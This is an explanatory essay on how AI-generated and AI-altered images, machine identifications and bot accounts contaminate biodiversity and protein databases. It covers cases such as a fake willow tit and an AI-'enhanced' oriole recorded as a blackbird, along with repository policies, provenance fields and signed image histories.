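# Keeping machine-generated claims from contaminating shared scientific records

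## Shared scientific records and how machine output enters them

A shared scientific repository is a database that many people add to and many others use. Some repositories hold gene or protein sequences, some hold preprints (papers posted before peer review), and some hold sightings of wild plants and animals. A curated repository has rules about what belongs in it, and people or programs that check entries against those rules. Until recently, a curator could usually assume that a picture of a bird was a real photograph of that bird. Contributors now also submit pictures, names and text generated by AI systems, and many of them don't realize that any of it is false.

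The best-documented cases involve wildlife sightings. iNaturalist is a nonprofit's website and app where anybody can post a photograph or sound recording of an organism and other users suggest what it is. eBird, a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, collects checklists of the birds an observer found on one outing. The photographs, sounds and videos that birders attach to those checklists go into the Macaulay Library, which eBird describes as the world's largest archive of biodiversity media. GBIF, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, gathers records from museums, monitoring programmes and platforms such as iNaturalist into one searchable index.

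Hundreds of scientific papers have used media from the Macaulay archive, which also supplies training data for Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and songs. Ecologists use iNaturalist to see whether plants are flowering early or species are moving north. In the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, Tony Iwane, iNaturalist's director of community support, compared the platform to a sensor of what is happening on Earth. Most of these users do not inspect the evidence behind each record, such as the photographs behind a million rows downloaded from GBIF.

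### Anatomy of a sighting

A record is an entry in a repository, made up of evidence and the claims that people attach to it. In *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, Kyoseva (2026) describes a small mammal photographed in May 2026 by a camera trap, a camera that fires automatically when an animal passes. The camera was in the Morrocoy reserves in Colombia, where the conservation organisation Sembrandopaz monitors wildlife. The photograph is the evidence. The claims about it are the place, the date and the identification, which is the claim that the evidence shows a particular species. Each of these can be faulty even when the others are sound. For example, a sharp photograph with the right species name may still have the wrong date.

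In this case, a general-purpose AI model wrongly proposed that the animal was *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon whose known range does not include Colombia. The model had the Colombian location and a description of the animal's posture, face and tail. Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto, an expert at EAFIT, a Colombian university, recognised the animal as a marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*.

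Machines both took the photograph and named the animal, but only the name was wrong. We can therefore infer very little about whether a record is true from the fact that a machine made it. Camera traps have no photographer, and ecologists rely on them for good reason. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy also uses a model to sort its camera-trap pictures into groups, which people then verify. According to Ryan, in *The Creatures Born From Code*, that model learned from more than 1.1 million human-vetted images.

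Whether an expert can correct a record depends largely on which part of it the machine supplied. Díaz Nieto could correct the Colombian identification because the photograph was accurate and still available. If the photograph itself is false, an expert can interpret it correctly and still identify the wrong animal.

### Five routes into a record

The crudest way for machine output to enter shared records is as generated media, meaning an image, sound or video that an AI system made wholly or mostly by itself and that matches no real event. This need not involve malice. eBird describes contributors who upload a generated picture of what they believe they saw. According to a reply in a thread on iNaturalist's forum, *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, people there have long posted other people's photographs for the same reason, because they failed to get their own. A reverse image search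 may find the original of a borrowed photograph, but a generated picture has no original, so the checker has to rely on mistakes in the picture, whether the season and habitat fit the species, and what else the account has posted.

Altered media are real photographs or recordings in which an editing tool has added, removed or changed detail. In one of eBird's examples, an AI enhancement tool altered a photograph of a grasshopper sparrow. The tool deleted the food in the bird's bill, drew a false lower bill in its place, and added a dark stripe on the face that many sparrows have but grasshopper sparrows do not. eBird acknowledges that its curators could find this very hard to detect. In sound recordings, noise reduction can erase the qualities of a call that identify the bird. The most useful check is to compare the submission with the original file, which usually only the contributor has.

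Machine identifications rest on real evidence that anyone can re-examine. iNaturalist's computer vision model suggests names when users upload photographs. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) reports that the model covers 112,613 taxa, most of them species and the rest broader groups such as genera. A taxon is added once users have supplied around 100 photographs and 60 observations of it, so the model is trained on the same records it helps to name. The platform has also accepted $1.5 million from Google's philanthropic arm to develop generative AI tools for identification. Users reacted badly to the news, as Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reported. Machine identification is probably the busiest of the five routes. Each identification needs a second opinion from someone who knows the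 group and has not simply accepted the same suggestion.

Machine-written text can enter scientific records as field notes, species descriptions, database summaries or whole papers. One harmless example is the OECD's *AI-Enhanced Bird Photos Undermine Scientific Research* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, which has a summary labelled "AI generated". Readers who see that label know to go to the underlying article. Unlabelled text is harder to deal with. eBird asks contributors who have no photograph for a written description or a field sketch, and a chatbot can write a fluent description of a bird that nobody saw. A written description has no visual details to inspect, so the checker must trace its statements back to a source or to the person who was there.

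Software can also run a whole account. A participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* imagined a prolific new identifier who turns out to be a bot. Another replied that such accounts are usually easy to spot, because an outside AI does worse than iNaturalist's own model and would look like a user spamming junk identifications. The Colombian marsupial fits that answer, but these accounts become harder to spot as general-purpose models improve. iNaturalist's community guidelines already allow it to suspend accounts that make its data less accurate, especially those that "behave like a machine" by adding a lot of content very quickly and ignoring messages. Detecting this requires looking at an account's activity over time, since each record might look fine alone.

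### The mantises, the willow tit and the blackbird

Kris Anderson, an independent mantis specialist who has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist, has reported on two AI-generated images of mantises from the site. His first report, *Synthetic Species* (March 2026), called on the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to prohibit AI-generated imagery in taxonomy. The image that prompted it showed anatomy that no mantis could have. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) describes a second, much more plausible image. A user had posted what looked like a dead leaf mantis, of the genus *Deroplatys*, supposedly from a tropical forest in Malaysia. It had the features such a mantis should have, including the leaf-shaped shield over its body. But the shape of the head, the antennae and the patterns on the body were all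 new to Anderson, Ryan writes, and he concluded that the animal did not exist. iNaturalist has since removed the picture.

Unfamiliar features are weak evidence that a picture was generated, because a real new species would have them too. Participants in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* also criticized Anderson's first report as a self-published opinion piece with no study behind it, written by a man who had seen one generated observation. His outlet, *Soothsayer: Journal of Mantodea Research*, consists mostly of his own articles, though the participant who looked through several volumes thought he still raised worthwhile points. The criticism seems fair about frequency, since two pictures cannot establish how often generated animals get onto the platform. They do establish that it happens, and the journal's standing hardly matters for that.

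A similar case involved the willow tit, which is extremely rare in northeast Scotland. In November 2025, news of one there excited birdwatchers on social media. Someone had uploaded a picture to a Scottish birding site that appeared to show the bird at a feeder. Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, noticed that its feet and beak were deformed and recognised the picture as a fake. He told Ryan that it had nearly fooled some ornithologists.

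In July 2026, Lees and colleagues, some of them iNaturalist staff, published a commentary on the problem in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. Its figure, which eBird reproduces in its policy on AI media, shows two experiments with Google's Gemini 3 model. In the first, the researchers asked for a photo-realistic male red-winged blackbird, a common North American species, seen from below through a long lens. The result was convincing, though perhaps missing a few tail feathers. In the second, they gave the model a real photograph of an epaulet oriole from the Brazilian Amazon and typed "make this look better". The model returned a bird that looked almost exactly like a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus and does not live in the Amazon. The researchers expect this picture to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers. Their prediction rests on one example, but seeing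 the pictures side by side makes it plausible.

Something similar has happened by accident. An iNaturalist user photographed an epaulet oriole in central Brazil, asked an AI tool to improve the picture, and posted the result. The edited image was recorded as Brazil's first red-winged blackbird until someone noticed the error and the platform hid the image. Some press accounts confuse this case with the researchers' demonstration, which was a deliberate test using a Macaulay Library photograph.

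Anyone who identified the bird in the Brazilian picture as a red-winged blackbird was reading the picture correctly, so more identifiers would only have added votes for the wrong bird. The obvious sign of the error was the location on the map. If the tool had happened to turn the oriole into another common Brazilian species, the location would not have looked wrong either.

Forged specimens are much older than AI. Ryan recalls the Charlton brimstone, a yellow butterfly with a blue moon on each wing that reached the scientific literature by 1763, before the Danish entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius saw that the moons had been painted onto a common brimstone. The Atlas of Living Australia, a national biodiversity database, has had to filter out unicorns and tyrannosaurs. Painting the butterfly took deliberate effort, whereas the photographer in Brazil only wanted a nicer picture. Lees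 thinks this sort of "beautifying" is much more common than attempts to pass off a fully generated image as a record.

### What 1,400 flags can and cannot measure

By the summer of 2026, users had flagged about 1,400 of the more than 610 million images on iNaturalist for AI use, according to the Irish Examiner. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* adds that about 600 of these carried the flag for fully generated images. It also reports that the researchers separately found several hundred suspect images across the Macaulay Library, iNaturalist and WikiAves, a Brazilian bird platform. Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* reports that iNaturalist withholds flagged records from the research data it shares with GBIF. This protects GBIF's users only from the images that somebody has noticed.

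The flags work out at about 2.3 per million images. It is tempting to read this as the prevalence, meaning the true share of images that have the fault, but the number of flags depends on two other quantities as well:

flags = N × [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here N is the number of images, p is the prevalence, d is the share of faulty images that users flag, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of sound images that users flag by mistake. Only N and the number of flags are known. If users never flag a sound image and catch half of the faulty ones, iNaturalist holds about 2,800 faulty images. If they catch one in a hundred, it holds 140,000, still only about one image in 4,400. False flags could also inflate the count. If users wrongly flagged one sound image in a million, those mistakes would account for about 610 of the 1,400 flags.

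Some evidence suggests that d is low. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a 2026 post on iNaturalist's forum, a user who had made AI versions of their own photographs pointed out that many identifiers confirm familiar species without opening the full observation. Stolen photographs are a rough comparison, and one participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* had seen blatantly stolen ones collect identifications from several people before anybody grew suspicious. iNaturalist has separate flags for fully generated and over-manipulated images, and the count includes about 600 of the first kind and 800 of the second. If Lees is right that altered pictures are much more common than fully generated ones, users are missing most of them. He allows for this in his commentary, which Hawking (2026) quotes in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*: "some or even many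 such images may go undetected".

Forum participants argue, however, that a fake record is convincing only if the season, the place and the account's other sightings fit the picture, and that people have little to gain by faking records on iNaturalist. Both points are reasonable, and false records may well be a tiny share of the total. But the arguments apply less to accidental alterations, where the photographer is honest and the season and place are correct. Even a tiny share of false records can also include some that matter. A single false blackbird can suggest that a species has moved to another continent, although a false picture of a common sparrow in a city park would make no difference that an ecologist would notice.

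Xinming Du's *Assistive AI and Data Manipulation in Citizen Science* tries to estimate the scale of the problem without counting flags. Participants in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* quoted the paper and then criticized it in detail. Du looked at eBird records from Brazil for rare species in municipalities with little forest. New pairings of a rare species with one of these municipalities rose about 20 percent, from 262 a year in 2017–2020 to 315 a year in 2021–2025. The harpy eagle, which depends on continuous rainforest, had no records before 2021 in municipalities with less than 5 percent forest cover, and several afterwards. eBird's automatic filters sent none of these for expert review.

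Du connects the rise with the spread of AI. Critics on the forum suggested other explanations. eBird may have gained many casual users in Brazil after the pandemic, and some of them may have trusted a wrong answer from an identification app, in which case the errors would be machine misidentifications of real birds. An eBird reviewer in Brazil blamed imprecise mapping. Visiting birders start a checklist at their hotel and leave it running all day while they drive from forest to forest, so forest birds appear in town. Another participant said that most of the very doubtful eBird records they had seen had no photograph or had one that showed another species, and asked how many of Du's odd records had photographs and how many of those looked generated. Without those two numbers, the increase could have any of several causes.

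## Deciding what to admit, refuse or keep apart

Nobody knows how many machine-made records wildlife platforms hold, but the platforms still need a rule for new uploads. A repository can refuse machine-made material, admit it with a label, or store it separately. Many do more than one of these, because a fake photograph of a bird should be treated differently from a predicted protein structure.

Refusal is simplest for people who use the data, since they have nothing to filter out. But it loses real sightings when an honest observer has only an over-processed photograph. It also takes up a lot of reviewers' time, because people upload forbidden material anyway and somebody has to find it. iNaturalist, for example, bans copied photographs. In a forum thread, *Changes to City Nature Challenge 2026*, a volunteer curator reported creating about 11,450 copyright flags in nearly eight months, at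 least 95 percent of them for pictures from the 2025 challenge, in which cities compete to record wildlife. At a minute per flag, that is 190 hours of unpaid work, and several other curators had made similar efforts. Generated pictures would probably take longer each, because a reverse image search cannot trace them.

Labelling loses the least data, but users must know that the label exists and filter on it. It can also upset volunteers. Scientific American reported that some iNaturalist users said they would delete their accounts after the platform announced a Google grant for generative AI tools. iNaturalist then promised to scrap the planned demo if it compromised data quality. If expert identifiers leave a platform, it loses the people who catch its errors.

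A separate store keeps machine-generated material out of the main collection without discarding it. The repository must then maintain two collections, and someone must decide when an entry may move from one to the other. This is worth doing only if the material has a use. A predicted protein structure is a hypothesis about a real protein that a laboratory can test. A generated picture of a bird that nobody photographed is of little use, except perhaps to people who train software to detect generated images.

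### eBird's rule for photographs and sounds

eBird's 2026 policy requires media to represent the organism, sound or environment faithfully, as it appeared at the time. This applies whichever tool the contributor used. One of eBird's examples of over-editing is a bald eagle whose feathers seem to change colour because somebody pushed the shadow setting to an extreme, without any AI.

eBird allows contributors to crop and straighten a photograph, correct its exposure, colour and lens distortion, remove marks left by dust on the sensor, and blend several exposures or shots focused at different distances. It accepts moderate sharpening and noise reduction, but prefers a blurry original to an artificially clarified version. It prohibits adding or removing objects, replacing skies, AI upscaling, and using "enhance" tools or chatbots that reconstruct detail. Contributors may not even delete a branch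 in front of the bird, because scientists use these photographs to study habitat and behaviour as well as to check the species. For video, contributors may trim and stabilise the footage but may not use AI to generate frames.

The policy is least clear about AI noise reduction. eBird allows it at "very low levels" that add no new detail, but warns that many tools add false detail at their default settings. A contributor who lowers the setting has no easy way to tell whether it is low enough.

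eBird makes no such allowance for sound recordings. Contributors may adjust the overall volume and apply light filters, but eBird refuses noise reduction, with or without AI, because it can damage the call itself. In *Preparing and uploading media*, eBird also asks for an accurate copy of the original field recording. It doesn't explain why photographs get more leeway, but the likely reason is that noise in a photograph is mostly fine grain, much smaller than a wing bar or a bill, so gentle smoothing leaves those features alone. In a recording, wind and a faint call can occupy the same frequencies at the same time. Software that subtracts the wind may remove part of the call too, and a listener can't tell that a note is missing. It may also remove other birds calling in the background. Listeners can't restore sounds that the contributor has deleted, whereas they can filter their own copy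 of a noisy original.

When there is no photograph, eBird prefers a field sketch made at the time to a generated picture. The sketch is better evidence, though it usually looks much worse. An observer can draw only what they noticed, so if they didn't see the legs, a reviewer can take that into account. An image generator fills such gaps with details typical of its training pictures. If someone asks it for a painted bunting, the picture will probably have the textbook markings whether or not the bird they saw had them, so it gives a reviewer little evidence beyond the name they typed.

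### Where iNaturalist draws its lines

eBird describes iNaturalist's policy as similar to its own. The two agree about the worst edits, but iNaturalist is more lenient about noise.

| Material | eBird | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate changes to exposure and colour | Accepted | Accepted |
| AI noise reduction in a photograph | Accepted at very low levels | Accepted |
| AI upscaling | Refused | Refused |
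| Removed objects or replaced sky | Refused | Refused |
| Cleaned-up sound | Light filters only, no noise reduction | Sound isolation filters accepted |
| Sketch made while observing | Accepted | Accepted in limited numbers |
| A phone's automatic enhancement | No separate rule | Generally accepted unless clearly inaccurate |

A birder could therefore clean up one recording, post it on both sites, and break the rules of only one.

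iNaturalist also separates generated media from altered media, though not consistently. iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* tells users to flag a picture that is wholly or mostly generated. If most of the picture is real but an edit has made it inaccurate, they should vote against its accuracy instead. However, iNaturalist's *How to suspend an account*, which the platform updated in July 2026, includes inaccurate edits in its definition of artificially generated media. A curator looking at the Brazilian oriole that an AI tool had turned into a blackbird could defend either treatment.

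iNaturalist does not allow machines to generate and post content, including observations, identifications and comments, "with no human oversight curating each piece of content". *Community Guidelines Update Re: Machine Generated Content* explains that neither the software nor the community could cope with the speed and volume of machine posts. Camera trap images are allowed if a person selects them. Anyone who wants to build a new app that posts to the site must apply for permission. Their account must be at least two months old and have made ten useful identifications in the past month.

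One participant in that discussion called the rule too broad. They wanted bots to post links to identification guides for difficult groups, and asked whether limiting posting speed would solve the problem. The objection is reasonable because a link to a guide makes no claim about the organism. But a speed limit would not stop a slow bot that posts wrong identifications and never answers questions about them.

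Rules about posting are easily confused with rules about editing. A participant in *AI Images and how to Flag Them?* explained that the ban on machine-generated content was aimed at scripts, whereas the question for an image is whether it accurately shows what the observer encountered. A photograph can be real or fake whether a person or a script posts it.

### Separate stores for proteins

Protein databases began keeping machine output apart long before wildlife platforms had to consider it. UniProt, a consortium of European and American institutes, divides its knowledgebase into Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. Expert curators review every Swiss-Prot entry, including its description of what the protein does. Software writes the annotations in TrEMBL, and no expert has reviewed them.

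In January 2026, UniProt (2026) counted 202,556,314 entries in TrEMBL and 574,627 in Swiss-Prot, a ratio of about 350 to one. By 4 November, Swiss-Prot had 576,073 entries, a net gain of 1,446 in just over nine months. At that pace, curators would need more than 100,000 years to work through TrEMBL. This somewhat understates their work, since they also revise old entries, but no realistic amount of hiring would let them review all of TrEMBL. If UniProt had required expert review before admitting any entry, it would have excluded nearly all of the entries it now holds.

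Experts review Swiss-Prot entries, but only 21 percent have direct protein-level evidence that the protein exists. For about 67 percent, the evidence is the protein's similarity to related proteins. Someone who wants only experimental findings must also check the evidence codes on individual claims.

UniProt is now moving many unreviewed entries out of the knowledgebase. *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) announced that UniProt would keep unreviewed proteins mainly from reference proteomes, the protein sets that best represent each species, along with some others that have valuable data, such as an experimental annotation or a 3D structure. UniProt estimated that the change could cut the number of proteins by 43 percent. The reason was the large number of newly sequenced genomes, not AI. The excluded sets remain available in UniParc, UniProt's sequence archive, and researchers who depend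 on one can ask UniProt to promote it. A UniProt webinar announcement dates the restriction to after the first half of 2026, so TrEMBL may be smaller now than it was in January.

The Protein Data Bank archives the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. According to RCSB PDB, its US data centre, the archive moved theoretical models to a separate location in July 2002. Since October 2006 it has refused them and accepted only structures determined substantially by experiment.

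Then predictions became much more useful. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 predicted structures in version 6, while the Protein Data Bank holds a little over 240,000 experimental ones. If the two were combined, only about one structure in a thousand would come from an experiment.

RCSB PDB therefore offers both experimental structures and predictions on its website without merging them. RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Models (CSMs) at RCSB.org Updated from AlphaFold, ModelArchive* reports over a million predictions there. RCSB PDB explains that a search returns only experimental structures unless the user moves a slider to include predictions. Experimental structures carry a flask icon, while predictions carry a computer icon and a confidence score for each amino acid. The default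 search setting probably protects more people than the icons do, because it also works for those who never learn what the icons mean.

Keeping predictions separate also makes mass corrections easier. Between versions 4 and 6, the AlphaFold database dropped 39,324,993 predictions following changes in UniProt, without anyone having to change an experimental structure.

### Four hard cases

Many phones reduce noise automatically, and some owners can't get an unprocessed image. In *AI Generated or Enhanced Images as "observations"*, an iNaturalist user described photographing a skunk through a window at night. The screen showed only black, but the phone's processing produced a painterly picture in which the skunk was visible. Another participant had seen photographs of non-biting midges in which editing had produced false wing veins, making the insects unidentifiable. iNaturalist would generally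 accept the phone's automatic processing, while an eBird contributor would have to guess whether the level of processing was "very low". Some participants wanted observers to upload the original as well, but many phones don't save one and iNaturalist doesn't support raw files. A better answer is to follow iNaturalist's advice for blurry photographs and identify the organism only as far as the evidence allows, so the skunk would be recorded as a skunk and the midge as a midge of unknown species.

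Suppose Merlin, the bird identification app, identifies a bird from its song, and the user adds it to a checklist without having seen the bird or recognised the song. eBird's media rule doesn't help if the user uploads no media, and the user has nothing to describe in writing. If they saved the recording, this is an ordinary machine identification, and the repository can admit it with a label and let an expert listen. Without a recording, the repository should refuse the record because, although the identification may well be right, nobody could correct it if it were wrong.

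A script that uploads a person's own checked records is much easier to accept, because it only saves them some clicking. iNaturalist's example of a suitable application is an app for uploading one's observations from a desktop computer. A participant in *Bird Buddy/Inaturalist Integration* made the same distinction for a bird-feeder camera, suggesting that fully automatic uploads might break the rule but that manual ones would be fine. iNaturalist cannot see whether anybody looked at the pictures, but it can measure how fast they arrive. Someone who spends ten seconds on each record can check about 2,900 in an eight-hour day, so the owner of an account that posts 10,000 newly checked records daily should be asked how they were checked.

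The wildlife platforms' reasoning also applies to museum labels. Suppose a language model transcribes the handwritten label on a beetle collected in 1910. The label is the evidence, and the transcription is a claim about it that anyone with a photograph of the label can check. Refusing the transcription could leave the specimen unsearchable for decades. The main danger is that the model will replace an illegible village name with a plausible one. A museum could publish the transcription with the photograph and mark it as unreviewed, as UniProt does with TrEMBL entries, until a person has compared the two. It should also tell the model to leave illegible words blank.

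### What makes a rule enforceable

Rules that name particular tools go out of date and start arguments about what counts as AI. Users in *AI edited vs AI generated images* argued over whether a camera's built-in processing qualifies, until one suggested asking how much "editorial freedom" the software should have, whatever people call it. eBird and iNaturalist are right to make accuracy the test. But a reviewer who wasn't there cannot judge accuracy directly, so the rule should also require something the reviewer can inspect, such as the original file where one exists. eBird already asks contributors to preserve the camera's metadata, which it may need to verify images.

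Contributors also need to be able to tell before they upload whether they are complying. They can do so with a ban on noise reduction in sound recordings, but not with a limit of "very low levels" of AI noise reduction. People are more likely to comply if they can submit something else, such as the blurry original, a sketch or a less specific identification.

Some cases will remain unclear even after the observer has answered questions, so the rule should specify in advance how to handle them. iNaturalist tells users to vote against an edited picture if they are certain it breaks the rules, and to consider asking the observer if they are unsure. This protects honest photographers but lets some false pictures through, which is a sensible compromise for a common sparrow. For a country's first record of a species, it would be safer to hold the record back until the observer produces the original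 picture or someone else finds the bird.

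## Recording who or what made each claim

A repository that accepts labelled machine output must decide what the label applies to. Suppose Ana photographs a ladybird on an ivy leaf in Bristol and uploads the picture. She accepts the platform model's suggestion that it is a harlequin ladybird, an invasive species in Britain. Another user, Tom, looks at the photograph and agrees. Ana also pastes in a chatbot-generated note that the beetle was eating aphids, though nobody saw it eat anything.

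Ana took the photograph, the model identified the ladybird, Tom gave a second opinion and the chatbot wrote the note. A single "AI-assisted" label on the whole record would help almost nobody. An ecologist who maps harlequins and avoids AI would throw out a good sighting. One who studies what ladybirds eat, and accepts AI-assisted records because the photographs are usually real, would count a meal that nobody saw. Each piece of evidence and each claim therefore needs its own provenance flag, a stored field that shows who or what produced it and how.

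Separate flags also make mistakes easier to undo. If one version of the model turns out to confuse harlequins with a native ladybird, the platform needs to find every name that version suggested, including those a person then accepted. *Challenges in Using AI-Based Citizen-Generated Plant Observations as Forensic Evidence* (2025), by researchers in Montpellier, calls for this kind of traceability so that plant sightings can be used as evidence in investigations of, for example, illegal cultivation in protected areas. Such evidence requires a record of which model version made each prediction and what the classifier, the volunteers and the expert botanists each contributed.

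### What Darwin Core can express

Most biodiversity databases exchange records in Darwin Core, a shared list of field names and definitions. The standards body Biodiversity Information Standards (TDWG) maintains the list. A platform can create flags for its own use, but a flag with no agreed field is unlikely to be usable in other databases.

The basisOfRecord field, which describes the kind of record, looks most relevant to AI. TDWG's *Darwin Core List of Terms* (2026) defines a HumanObservation as the output of a human observation process and a MachineObservation as the output of a machine observation process, and it gives a photograph as an example of a machine observation. Yet iNaturalist sends its photographic records to GBIF as human observations.

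In the GBIF forum discussion *Understanding basis of record*, one user called the field "quite a tricky term". According to one reply, the value depends on who made the observation. Someone who sees a bird and photographs it has made a human observation, and the photograph documents it. A sensor-triggered camera makes a machine observation, because nobody needs to be there. *Use Case*, a working document about iNaturalist's data that includes a model dated April 2024, takes the opposite view and describes the platform's photographic records as "incorrectly labeled".

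The forum reply's distinction is more useful, although TDWG's own example supports the working document. The choice between them hardly matters for AI. On the forum's reading, Ana's sighting is a human observation even if only a model identified the beetle, while a camera-trap picture identified by a world expert is a machine observation. Excluding machine observations to avoid AI errors would therefore remove the expert's identification and keep the model's. On the working document's reading, it would remove both, along with nearly every photograph on iNaturalist. Under both readings, a generated picture gets the same value as a real photograph.

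The identifiedBy field is much more helpful. TDWG's *Changed terms report* shows that the field used to hold the names of people, groups or organizations. Since 26 May 2026 it has held the name of any "agent", including software, and TDWG has added the example "MegaDetector V5", a program that finds animals in camera-trap pictures. In the GitHub discussion *What or who is the agent?*, one participant describes trying to convince people to enter the person or algorithm that made the identification.

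The field is plain text, so a reader may still not know whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a model or a volunteer. A new field, agentType, could settle that, but TDWG's examples (person, group, organization and camera) don't include software. One database might write "software" and another "AI model", and a search for one term would miss records that use the other. The name field also accepts several names separated by vertical bars. An entry of "Vision 4.2 | Ana | Tom" would name everybody involved without showing who proposed the name, who accepted it and who checked it. TDWG warns users not to infer anything from the order of entries in the companion field, which holds identifiers instead of names.

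The field identificationVerificationStatus records how far somebody has verified an identification, such as 0 for unverified. It doesn't record who did the checking or whether they had already seen the model's answer. A repository can explain both in the free-text field identificationRemarks. But if one platform writes "accepted CV suggestion" and another writes "AI ID, user agreed", no simple filter will find all such records.

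In 2026, TDWG added identificationType to record the kind of evidence behind a name, such as geography, nucleotide analysis or media. It doesn't distinguish people from machines, because an identification based on a photograph would be labelled "media" whether an expert or a model made it.

Darwin Core's general notes field, occurrenceRemarks, has no accompanying author field, so a chatbot's note looks like the observer's. Another 2026 addition addresses this problem. TDWG now allows a separate "assertion" about almost anything in a record, with an assertionBy field for who or what made it. TDWG lists "ChatGPT" as an example value for that field.

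TDWG's *Darwin Core conceptual model* (2026) treats an identification as an opinion by an agent, "human or otherwise", and allows one organism to have many of them, including outdated and conflicting ones. Photographs and sounds are separate entities, and an identification can point to the one it rests on. This is very close to what Ana's record needs. The main gap is that Darwin Core has no field for whether a picture is generated or altered. Its sister standard for media, Audiovisual Core, has a field called resourceCreationTechnique that covers retouching, but it is free text, so here too people can describe the same thing in different words.

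All this is very new. TDWG's *Darwin Core additions ratified* (2026) explains that the conceptual model took about five years and that GBIF still had to build its own implementation of the accompanying data format. TDWG's *Darwin Core Public Review* (2026) opened the first table layouts for that format for comment in July, with publication expected in early October. The review's named topics include minerals and measurement units, but not a vocabulary for AI. TDWG plans three such reviews a year, so somebody could propose an AI vocabulary fairly soon.

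### How three databases mark a machine's suggestion

iNaturalist puts a small icon beside an identification when the user picked the name from the computer vision model's suggestions. This is useful, but it records a click and not how the person reached their opinion. An expert who recognises a beetle at once and picks it from the menu to save typing gets the icon. A beginner who reads the suggestion, closes the menu and types the same name does not. Anyone who treats unmarked identifications as independent of the model will therefore be wrong some of the time. The identification also appears under the user's name, so the model's suggestion and the user's judgment share one entry.

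NatureMapr, an Australian platform for wildlife sightings, lists a machine's identification as a separate entry in a record's identification history. In one record (NatureMapr, 2025), the history shows that "CarbonAI" identified a praying mantis as *Orthodera ministralis* on 17 October 2025, and the record's status is unverified. Readers can see that no person has endorsed the name. If an expert later endorses or disputes it, the history can show both opinions. However, the history gives no version number for CarbonAI, so the date is the only clue to which version named the mantis.

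Geneticists have been doing this for much longer. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes and their products do. Each annotation links a gene product to a function and carries a code for the evidence, including these:

| Code | Stands for | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Inferred from Direct Assay | An experiment tested the function directly |
| IMP | Inferred from Mutant Phenotype | Researchers inferred the function from what happened when the gene changed |
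| ISS | Inferred from Sequence or Structural Similarity | A curator judged that the gene resembles one with a known function |
| TAS | Traceable Author Statement | An author stated the function and cited the original evidence |
| IEA | Inferred from Electronic Annotation | Software assigned the function and no curator reviewed that annotation |

The distinction between ISS and IEA is the most useful part for wildlife platforms. Both codes can rest on the same computer comparison of two sequences, but only ISS requires a curator to look at the result. Because the codes attach to individual annotations, one protein can have both an experimentally proven function and a machine-inferred one. Labeling each annotation is useful even in UniProt, which also stores reviewed and unreviewed entries separately.

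The codes describe evidence but do not rank its quality. A well-tested automatic rule may be more reliable than a single old experiment. IEA also covers many different programs, so a reader who wants to know which one made an annotation has to follow the annotation's reference to a description of the method.

A wildlife platform could copy the idea with a short fixed list of values: "model alone", "person accepted a model's suggestion", "person named it before seeing a suggestion", and "unknown". To use the third value, the platform would have to hide suggestions until the user had entered a name or given up, which would annoy users in a hurry. It could make hiding suggestions an option for experienced identifiers, whose independent opinions are the most valuable.

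### What a signed image history proves

None of these fields can show whether Ana's photograph came from a camera. Content Credentials, a format for signed histories of media files, are meant to help. They come from C2PA, a coalition that grew out of projects led by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. According to IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, the credentials can show who produced a file, when, with which tools, and what edits were made.

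If Ana's phone supports them, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The phone writes down some statements about the picture, such as the time and the fact that a camera captured it.
2. It calculates a hash of the image file, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anybody changed the image.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that identifies whose key it is.
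4. If Ana crops the picture in software that supports the format, the software adds a new signed entry that describes the crop and refers back to the first.
5. Anybody who receives the file can recalculate the hash, check the signature against the certificate, and decide whether they trust whoever issued it.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key attached these statements to this file and that nobody has changed either since, but not that the statements are true. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification deliberately limits checks to whether the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering, without judging whether they are "good" or "bad". Somebody who photographs a generated image of a willow tit on a screen could therefore get a valid history of a camera capture. A valid history that names an image generator is more informative, because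 hardly anybody has a reason to pass off a real photograph as a generated one.

A missing history doesn't show whether an image was machine-generated. C2PA (2025) describes adoption as opt-in. In spring 2026, a participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* believed that the latest Pixel and top Samsung phones, Photoshop and the major image generators all wrote credentials, but that few dedicated cameras did. A screenshot of a generated picture also lacks the original's credentials.

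A missing history should do little to convince anyone that a picture is generated. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of real photographs and 95 percent of generated pictures arrive without credentials. A missing history then multiplies the odds that a picture is generated by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If one upload in a thousand is generated, the rate among uploads without credentials is about 1.06 in a thousand. People may react much more strongly. Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that the absence of this data can itself lower trust in a file. This would be unfair to birders with older cameras, so a repository should store a missing history as "not available" and never as "failed".

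A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that an image generator makes across the pixels. People can't see it, but a matching detector can find it. Google, for example, puts its SynthID watermark in images that its Gemini app generates or edits. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot or the removal of all the file's metadata. A watermark can also carry an identifier that links to a stored copy of the signed history.

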